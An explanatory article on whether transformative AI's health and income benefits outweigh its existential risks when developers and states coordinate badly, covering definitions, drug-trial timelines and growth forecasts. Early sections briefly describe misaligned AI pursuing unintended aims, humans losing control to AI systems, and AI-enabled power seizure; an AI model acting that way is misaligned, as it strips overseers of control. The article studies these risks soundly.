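# Whether the long-term benefits of transformative AI outweigh its risks when people coordinate badly

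## What the question asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most people who think it will arrive expect it to bring great benefits, such as cures for major diseases and much higher incomes. Many of them also think it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends partly on the technology and partly on whether companies and governments can coordinate. Companies can't set safety standards for their rivals, and governments can't set them for other states, so some developers may be careless even if others are careful.

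### Terms

The American grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave "transformative AI" this sense in 2016 and added a more detailed test. A system passes if it can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that goes on to drive a change of that size. It also passes if it can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of a human worker. Finally, it passes if it is itself the technology behind the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

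Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers underestimate how large a change the term implies. They think of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. Growiec and Prettner (2025) set an even higher bar in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where they reserve the term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can.

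Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. AI could be transformative while falling far short of that. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously and still be poor at running a company or calming a child. The difference matters because AI could raise incomes without being superintelligent, but fears of losing control mostly concern superintelligence.

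An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Growiec and Prettner point out that a conflict between the system's objective and human interests, for example over who gets energy and computing power, is enough for misalignment. The system does not have to be malicious or conscious.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. People could survive one. If a small group used AI to seize power and nobody could ever remove it, that would count, and the AI might have done exactly what its owners wanted. 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, lists this kind of takeover beside loss of control to the AI systems themselves. (80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice.)

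A coordination failure is an outcome worse for all the parties than one they could have reached by acting together. Elon Musk has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", but he has indicated that he takes part in the race to superintelligence because it would happen even without him. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites him as an example of this problem. If every developer reasons this way, all of them race, including those who would have preferred that nobody did.

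### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of expert work and have begun to speed up AI research itself. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that Williams (2026) calls the field's most famous problem in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the real freelance projects in the Remote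 Labor Index to a professional standard when the test came out in October 2025, and that the best score had risen to 15.8% less than eight months later. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR judged that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models faster. Its central estimate is about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. None of this yet passes Open Philanthropy's test for jobs, since remote freelance work is a small part of all paid work and even Claude Fable 5, the model that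 reached 15.8%, failed on more than four projects in five. But the share of projects completed grew sixfold in under eight months, which leaves governments little time to prepare for a model that does pass.

### Three questions under one name

Someone who asks whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks may have any of these in mind:

- Is the world better off getting transformative AI at some point than never having it?
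- Is it good to build it at the present pace and under present institutions?
- Would it be good if people governed it well?

Someone can oppose the present course of AI development and still, without contradiction, favour building the technology with enough care. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI. Yet the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the work.

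Much public argument about AI confuses whether it is worth having at some point with whether the present course is good. An optimist who says AI could end cancer gives a reason to want it eventually, and a critic who replies that companies are cutting corners can also be right, because that is an objection to how AI is being developed now. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's case for moving quickly abhorrent "given the present circumstances", which leaves room for a different verdict in different circumstances.

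### The world without AI

Any verdict also depends on what AI is compared with, and a world without it is not safe. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that humanity would still face other threats to its survival, some from technologies not yet invented. He therefore compares developing AI to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person gains nothing by playing. The operation might kill the patient, but without it his small daily risk of death accumulates over time.

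The comparison fairly corrects anyone who counts only the deaths that AI might cause, but how much it proves depends on the alternative being considered. If the alternative is never to build AI, all deaths from disease and ageing count, for as long as people would otherwise have gone on dying, whereas if it is to build AI more slowly, only the deaths during the delay count. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay. AI could have prevented only some of those deaths, since new treatments take time to develop and to reach patients. The loss would still be enormous, but it would be finite, and a large enough fall in the risk of extinction could justify it.

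The other dangers that AI might remove need to be counted with the same care. Growiec and Prettner report two estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at about one in six, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put it at 9% in early 2025, with AI contributing about eight points. That leaves roughly seven points for all other dangers in Ord's estimate and one in Metaculus's, so on either estimate AI adds more danger this century than it could remove. Over many centuries, AI could remove more danger than it adds, because the other risks keep accumulating while the transition to superintelligence happens only once.

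The comparison with the heart patient is also imperfect because he has one surgeon and can choose the date of his operation, while several companies and states can each develop transformative AI without asking the others, and everyone bears the risk. Bostrom's advice for many cases is to develop AI quickly until it is close to superintelligence, then pause briefly before full deployment. This presupposes that someone can make all the developers pause.

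### The optimistic argument and its denial

The case for optimism about the long term rests on four premises:

1. The gains in health and income would be very large.
2. Those gains would reach most people, and the change in work would be bearable.
3. Good governance can make the risk of existential catastrophe small.
4. Humanity will govern AI well enough.

Optimists conclude that if all four premises hold, the benefits outweigh the risks. The first three alone support only the claim that AI would be good if people governed it well. The fourth turns this into a prediction about the real world. Someone could accept the fourth premise because she expects institutions to improve in time, perhaps after a frightening accident, and still condemn the present course.

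The argument also assumes, without saying so, that very large gains outweigh a small risk of losing everything, which is not obvious. In Growiec and Prettner's economic model, a planner acting for all of humanity would often choose not to develop transformative AI if the risk of extinction could not fall to zero. The result reverses only if human welfare can rise without limit as people get richer. The acceptable level of risk therefore depends on how much extra income and extra years of life are worth, and on whether people not yet born count.

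Pessimists can accept that transformative AI would bring long-term benefits, and even that these would be shared fairly. But they deny either that good governance can make the risk small or that humanity will govern well enough. Either denial is enough to keep them from concluding that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to denying that governance can make the risk small, at least in this century. According to Bostrom, they think the arrival of superintelligence means almost certain doom. If nobody knows how to give such a system the aims its makers intend, a conscientious world authority that built one would fail as surely as a reckless start-up. Good governance would then mean not building it for a long time. So the premise that governance can make the risk small may hold for a project that can take a hundred years but not for one that must finish in ten.

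Other pessimists think the problem can be solved but expect that people won't solve it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that if the United States and China each try to reach human-level AI first, both will be tempted to skimp on safety and on the rules that require it. 80,000 Hours points to incentives within each country, where companies want revenue and feel pressure to move fast, and politicians look to the next election. Growiec and Prettner argue that a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions will be slower than a rival that hands them to AI, so firms may give up control one after another even if none of them wants to. These arguments give reason to expect trouble but don't prove it will happen, and they are weaker where competition is less intense. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not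 yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they see room for American restraint and for cooperation.

The two denials lead to different policies. A treaty between Washington and Beijing to build superintelligence carefully would not change the mind of someone who thinks making it safe will be impossible for decades, but it would be very good news to someone whose only doubt is about coordination, provided the parties could check that everyone was keeping it.

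A little arithmetic shows how the premises about governance fit together. Let *g* be the probability that humanity governs AI well, *a* the probability of existential catastrophe if it does, and *b* the probability if it does not. Then

overall risk = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1% with good governance (*a*) and 20% without it (*b*). If good governance is 90% likely, the overall risk is 2.9%. If it is 50% likely, the overall risk is 10.5%, and even a perfect safety technique would lower that only to 10% if only well-governed developers used it. A cheap technique that careless developers also adopted would reduce the risk more, because it would lower *b*.

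### Choices and dice

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that it was a mistake to imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero, which would make how to build AI as important a question as whether to build it.

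This defence of the third premise is persuasive as far as it goes. Nobody can work out the probability of an AI catastrophe from the laws of nature alone. But many different people make the choices Amodei lists. Anthropic can decide how to train Claude but not how a competitor trains its models. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible" as well as undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build transformative AI first. A halt is infeasible because too many parties would have to agree to it and trust one another to comply. For any one company or government, then, part of the risk depends on its own decisions and the rest depends on what others do, which is effectively a matter of chance if it cannot influence them.

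Amodei thinks a careful company can influence the others. He says that when job candidates told rival firms they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, those firms became much more interested in the practice. He also expects carefully built AI to help defend against the careless kind. The first claim is a chief executive's testimony about his own company's good effects, and the second is a forecast. He concedes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom and that the industry now needs to slow down, though not to stop, so his disagreement with the pessimists is narrower than the remark about dice suggests. In the example above, two people could accept the same 1% and the same 20% and still give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of twenty, because one was sure of good governance and the other of a race.

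## How much AI could improve health

The first premise of the optimistic argument is that the gains in health and income would be very large. The best-known forecast for health is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicts that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He expects such models to make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls these predictions guesses and says the list will almost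 certainly be wrong in its details.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually new ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, and that AI could supply those researchers. It would choose experiments, direct laboratory robots and human assistants, invent new instruments and analyse the data.

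Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Good data are also often missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws restrict what researchers may do to people.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", or by roughly 2031 to 2036. This is bolder than the earlier forecast in one respect, because the period starts from the essay's publication rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. The same essay proposes that companies slow down, so Amodei was not using the prediction to argue for speed.

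CRISPR also shows the main problem with his timetable. Scientists turned it into a gene editor in 2012, but regulators didn't approve the first medicine based on it until late 2023. AI might produce ten such discoveries a year, but someone would still have to turn each one into a treatment.

### From an idea to a patient

Drug developers first choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. They then design a molecule that acts on it and test the molecule in animals and later in people. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). The table below sets out the steps. The figures for human trials come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The time for finding a molecule is an industry average from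 *AI Meets IPF*, by Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI.

| Step | Usual time | Share of drugs that pass | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | | Ideas, data and laboratory work |
| Animal tests | Months or more | | Biology |
| Phase I: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Safety checks |
| Phase II: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Recruitment and the course of the disease |
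| Phase III: comparison with the alternative, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Recruitment and the course of the disease |
| Approval | About 6 months under priority review | | Regulation |
| Manufacture and delivery | Varies widely | | Factories, prices and clinics |

AI has shortened the first step of drug development most. Insilico says it now needs 13 months on average to find a molecule worth testing in people. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, expects AI to help with later steps too, by finding suitable patients, choosing trial sites and drafting documents for regulators. But doctors still have to treat patients and follow them until the outcome is clear, which takes a long time when a disease progresses slowly, however much computing power is available.

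Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, 4 of them in the laboratory. If AI cuts the laboratory work to 1 year and changes nothing else, development takes 9 years. Even if the laboratory work took no time, development would still take 8. A project that began today on the nine-year schedule would reach patients at the end of 2035, close to the end of Amodei's window, if it succeeded on the first attempt. By the FDA's figures, only about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. If every drug passed Phase I, that number would rise to about 9. Doubling the Phase II success rate instead would raise it to about 13.

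AI could still increase the number of new medicines by starting many projects at once, if companies could find enough patients and hospitals for the trials. But curing most major diseases within ten years would require much shorter trials. Amodei thinks this is possible. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many patients. A drug that cured a disease would need a much smaller trial, and regulators would approve it faster. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 received approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks a very effective drug could realistically take about a year from start to finish.

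This is a good argument for treatments that work quickly, but it is weaker for diseases that take years to develop and for side effects that are rare or appear late, because a stronger drug does not make these appear any sooner. The COVID-19 vaccine trials also produced results quickly because so many people were catching the virus. Amodei acknowledges the problem for ageing, which takes decades. Researchers would need an early measurement that reliably predicts whether a treatment is slowing it.

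### Results in patients

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports a Phase III trial in which 606 adults took either zasocitinib or deucravacitinib, an existing drug of the same type. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of the zasocitinib group had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% of the deucravacitinib group. In two earlier Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, about 70% of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% of those on placebo. The FDA should decide whether to approve it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

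These are large, measured benefits to patients, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed to them. Nimbus Therapeutics, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and targeted a protein that other drugmakers already knew. Its head of research told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even this successful drug will have taken about seven years to reach a regulatory decision.

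AI had a much larger part in rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and eventually kills. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target as well as to design the molecule. In a 12-week Phase IIa trial in China with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 among the 17 on placebo. The result is promising, but the groups were small and the margins of error overlap. Insilico describes the safety profile as manageable, but AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports serious adverse events in seven patients on the highest dose and three on placebo. The data on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

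Testing rentosertib in patients is taking much longer than finding it did. Insilico found the molecule in 18 months. The Phase IIa trial ran from June 2023 to August 2024, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks, and another two years passed before the first Phase III patient received a dose. The Phase III trial will treat about 320 patients for a year each, and its main results are due around October 2029.

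Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve an antibody for severe asthma and is testing it in two Phase III trials of 786 people each, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029. Moderna and Merck have run a Phase III trial in which AI chose the tumour targets for each cancer patient. Other candidates have failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial.

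The best count for AI-discovered drugs as a group is in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), which found that 80% to 90% of the molecules had passed Phase I. *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (Dubach, 2026) puts the historical average at 40% to 65%, though the improvement looks smaller against the FDA's figure of 70%. In Phase II, which first tests whether a drug works in patients, about 40% of the AI molecules passed, close to the historical average. The sample was small, but it suggests that AI has become good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties and is not yet better than people at picking ones that treat the disease.

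AI can also improve care without new drugs, and some of the evidence comes from large randomised trials. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with either AI support or the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have done harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. The AI group had about 12% fewer of these, but the difference could be due to chance. The saving in radiologists' time is well established, but any effect on deaths will take years to measure.

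### The missing biology

Sceptics say AI has mostly sped up the part of drug development that was already going well. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review that Andreas Bender led and Shaywitz co-wrote, makes this case in detail. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, quote its verdict that the clinical impact of AI has been "disappointingly limited". Scientists already know more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs have ever reached the market. Most of the remaining difficulty is in choosing a target that drives the disease and getting enough of the drug to the right tissue without doing harm.

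Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, thinks the main obstacle is that people don't understand human biology well enough. According to Shaywitz, she warns that applying AI to poorly understood biology may mostly produce failures faster. Drug companies already concentrate on the few targets they trust, and about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. Koller also explains why medicine might progress more slowly than programming or mathematics. A computer can check code or a formal proof quickly and cheaply, so an AI system can try again thousands of times. Finding out whether a drug makes patients better can take years and cost millions of dollars.

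Amodei replies that critics picture AI as a tool for analysing existing data, whereas he means a system that does the whole of a biologist's job. Such a system could run the experiments that fill the gaps Koller describes. Koller expects AI to transform human health eventually, and thinks researchers can make medicines without first understanding all of biology. Better knowledge of a disease might also yield biomarkers, early signs in the blood or on a scan that predict how a patient will do, and trials using them could finish sooner. Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at Merck, agrees but warns that proving a biomarker reliable is slow. Researchers have to collect the early signs and then wait for the outcomes in enough patients. A company that pays for this work also helps its competitors, so public funders may have to fund it.

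The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from older AI. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than anything Nimbus had in 2020, and drugs that people design with them haven't had time to complete trials. So the record can't show that Amodei is wrong about what powerful AI will do. But it gives good reason to doubt his dates, because the longest delays have come after the step that AI speeds up most. The first premise of the optimistic argument can still hold on a slower schedule, since a cure for Alzheimer's in 2050 would be a very large gain. A slower schedule weakens the argument against delay more, because a short delay would then cause fewer deaths.

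### Who would get the cures

A new treatment helps only the people who can get it, and it can take years to reach most of those who need it. In 1996, doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of three drugs, and AIDS deaths there fell sharply. The World Health Organization estimated that at the end of 2003, only about 400,000 of the six million people in developing countries who needed the drugs were getting them.

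Price was the first obstacle. Treatment cost $10,000 or more a year, largely because patents kept cheaper competitors out. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a drug combination for $350 a year, which showed how little of the price came from production. Somebody still had to buy the drugs and run the clinics, and treatment spread widely only after donors created the Global Fund in 2002 and the United States launched its AIDS programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. Access also depended on national governments. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government held back treatment. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that this led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

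AI could remove some of these obstacles. It could plan medicine deliveries better, or help invent treatments that are easier to deliver, such as a malaria vaccine that works after one dose. But a company with a patent on an AI-designed drug could still charge far more than the drug costs to make, and AI can't make a donor pay or a president accept the evidence. Amodei says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI did little for the developing world. He guesses that perhaps half of its health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, if governments, charities and AI companies make a huge effort. By comparison, seven years after the breakthrough in HIV treatment, about 7% of the people in developing countries who needed it were getting it.

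## How much AI could raise incomes

Optimists also expect AI to make people much richer. How much richer depends mostly on whether AI changes the rate of economic growth, because small differences in that rate compound. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Another 25 years at that rate would raise an income of $60,000 to about $98,000, while 25 years at 10% would raise it to about $650,000.

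### Why growth might speed up

Economists trace long-run growth largely to new ideas. Any number of factories can use the same vaccine design at once, whereas only one person can use a laptop at a time. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, and until now people have had to find them. Charles Jones writes in *A.I. & Economic Growth* (2025) that ideas are getting harder to find. The chip industry sustained progress of about 35% a year only by employing more and more researchers, and the whole economy likewise needs ever more research effort just to keep growing at 2%.

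If machines could do the research, the supply of researchers would no longer depend on how many people have the talent and training. It would depend on the number of computers, and a richer economy can build more of those. The extra computers would find more ideas, which would make the economy richer again. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, writes the extreme case, in which machines do all the research, as

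new ideas per year = *K* × *A*ᵠ

where *K* is the stock of machines, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and φ measures how far existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. The number of human scientists does not appear in the equation. Growth can then explode, for example if φ is positive. If people still have to do some of the research, and machines take over the rest at a constant pace, growth settles at a steady rate instead.

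Growiec and Prettner expect that once machines can do every job, economic growth could approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20% to 30% a year. They assume that chips keep improving as fast as before and that energy and other hardware do not run short. Growth of 20% a year for 25 years would multiply income by about 95.

### The tasks that remain

The main counter-argument is that the work AI cannot do will limit how much total output can grow. If a product takes ten hours of work, AI does eight of them instantly and for free, and all the workers move to the other two, the same workforce can make five times as much. Improving the AI's performance on those eight hours cannot raise output any further. In general, if AI does a share *β* of the work and production needs every task in fixed proportions, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *β*). This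 limit is 20 when AI does 95% of the work and 100 when it does 99%, and it disappears only when AI can do all of it.

Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. An office computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but American growth has stayed near 2%, according to a summary of Jones's work on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). Electricity, engines and antibiotics didn't raise the long-run growth rate either. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest of them.

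*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) quantifies this argument. Its results depend heavily on σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, production needs fixed proportions, as in the example above. When it is 1, an unlimited supply of one task would allow unlimited output. The paper assumes a σ of 0.3, in which case free and unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 2%, because software is only about 2% of the economy. Free and unlimited cognitive work, which the paper takes to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by a little under a fifth. If σ were 0.75, free and unlimited cognitive work would more than triple GDP.

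These gains are small partly because the calculation does not move displaced workers to other tasks. By the same formula, AI that took over 80% of the economy would only double output. If all the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, output would rise about tenfold. This is more than the fivefold limit because, when σ is above 0, plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work.

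Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which AI also helps with research. In their slow case, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In their fast case, machines improve in every industry as quickly as they have in computing. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do. The fast case starts from growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

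The slow case also rests on a weak estimate. To measure how much work machines had taken over since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than workers, rather than 3.6. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog, argues that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Its author expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in an updated version of the fast case.

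The argument about weak links is sound, but it doesn't show how long the links will last. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will keep for decades include comforting a patient with dementia and rewiring an old building. Those jobs require physical as well as mental abilities, so how long people keep them depends heavily on progress in robotics. The slow case could easily be too slow if AI systems that learn many jobs at once take over work faster than earlier single-job machines did.

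Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the gains from AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker can do great harm by breaking a single link, such as the financial system.

### The forecasts compared

The best-known low forecast is Daron Acemoglu's from 2024. He calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it could help with were of little value or beyond what it could do reliably. In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that they used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs. The formula multiplies the share of work that AI can profitably do by the saving on that work. Both inputs quickly became outdated, since AI can now do far more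 than in 2024. Aghion and Bunel also note that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI automated research.

In a more recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the typical economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. If AI surpassed humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, which the economists thought 14% likely, they still expected growth of only 3.5% a year, though they thought anything from 1% to 7% was plausible. Their reasons for not expecting faster growth included the decades that electricity and computers took to spread, and shortages of energy and chips.

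| Forecast | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | Towards 20% to 30% a year | Machines do every task, with enough energy and hardware |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 | Every industry automates as computing did |
| AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 5.3% a year in the late 2040s | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
| Economists in the same survey | 3.5% a year in the late 2040s | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
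| Economists in the same survey | 2.5% a year in the late 2040s | Their own expectations of AI progress |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Automation continues as it has since 1950 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.5 to 1.3 points added each year | AI does the tasks within reach of GPT-4, a 2023 model |
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points added each year | AI profitably does only a few tasks |

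Much of the gap between the top and middle of the table comes from the difference between "every task" and "most tasks". Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. The rapid progress of 2026 therefore doesn't settle the argument, because an economist who had expected slower progress could acknowledge it and still raise her growth forecast by only a percentage point.

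### What the economy shows so far

Economic data show spending on AI more clearly than AI's effect on productivity. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Furman added that the economy would still have grown without the investment boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

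His newer estimate is far smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the United States with and without the boom. He found that building data centers had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. This spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumes that three-quarters of the increase went to imports, which add to other countries' output. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend, bring the total effect to about 0.6%.

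These gains could reverse. In Furman's simulation, if construction stopped and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession, though their most common guess is that the recession will start in 2029 or later.

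For AI to make people much richer, workers and machines have to produce more, and the evidence for that is mixed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it rose 2.4%, only slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

A stricter measure of productivity, which removes the effects of adding equipment and of working people and machines harder, grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that the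 recent improvement probably has older causes. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so a large effect would have been surprising. The data rule out a growth explosion so far, but they provide little evidence about the 2030s.

### Who would own the gains

Part of the optimistic argument's second premise is that the gains would reach most people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the conditions that produce the fastest growth are also the worst for sharing it through wages. If machines can do every task, growth explodes and the owners of capital eventually receive all income. Growth is slower if people remain essential for some tasks, but their work is scarce and therefore well paid, and the capital owners' share falls towards zero. An optimist who expects growth of 20% a year therefore can't count on wages to spread the gains.

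American workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the BLS series began in 1947. AI probably doesn't explain much of this yet, because few firms use it heavily. AI has had a clearer effect on share prices. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of the US stock market since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the richest tenth of American households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly.

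A few companies also pay for much of the computing power. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and should exceed $800 billion in 2026. These companies increasingly rent data centers that investment funds and other lenders finance. This spreads ownership among more investors, but mostly people and institutions that already have capital.

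People can benefit from AI as customers without owning any of it. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, disputes the economist Paul Krugman's view that the boom serves only oligarchs. Smith points out that Krugman once dismissed the internet, which later benefited consumers greatly. Poor countries might gain in the same way, by using AI that others built. A cheap medical model could help a clinic with no specialists more than a hospital with fifty.

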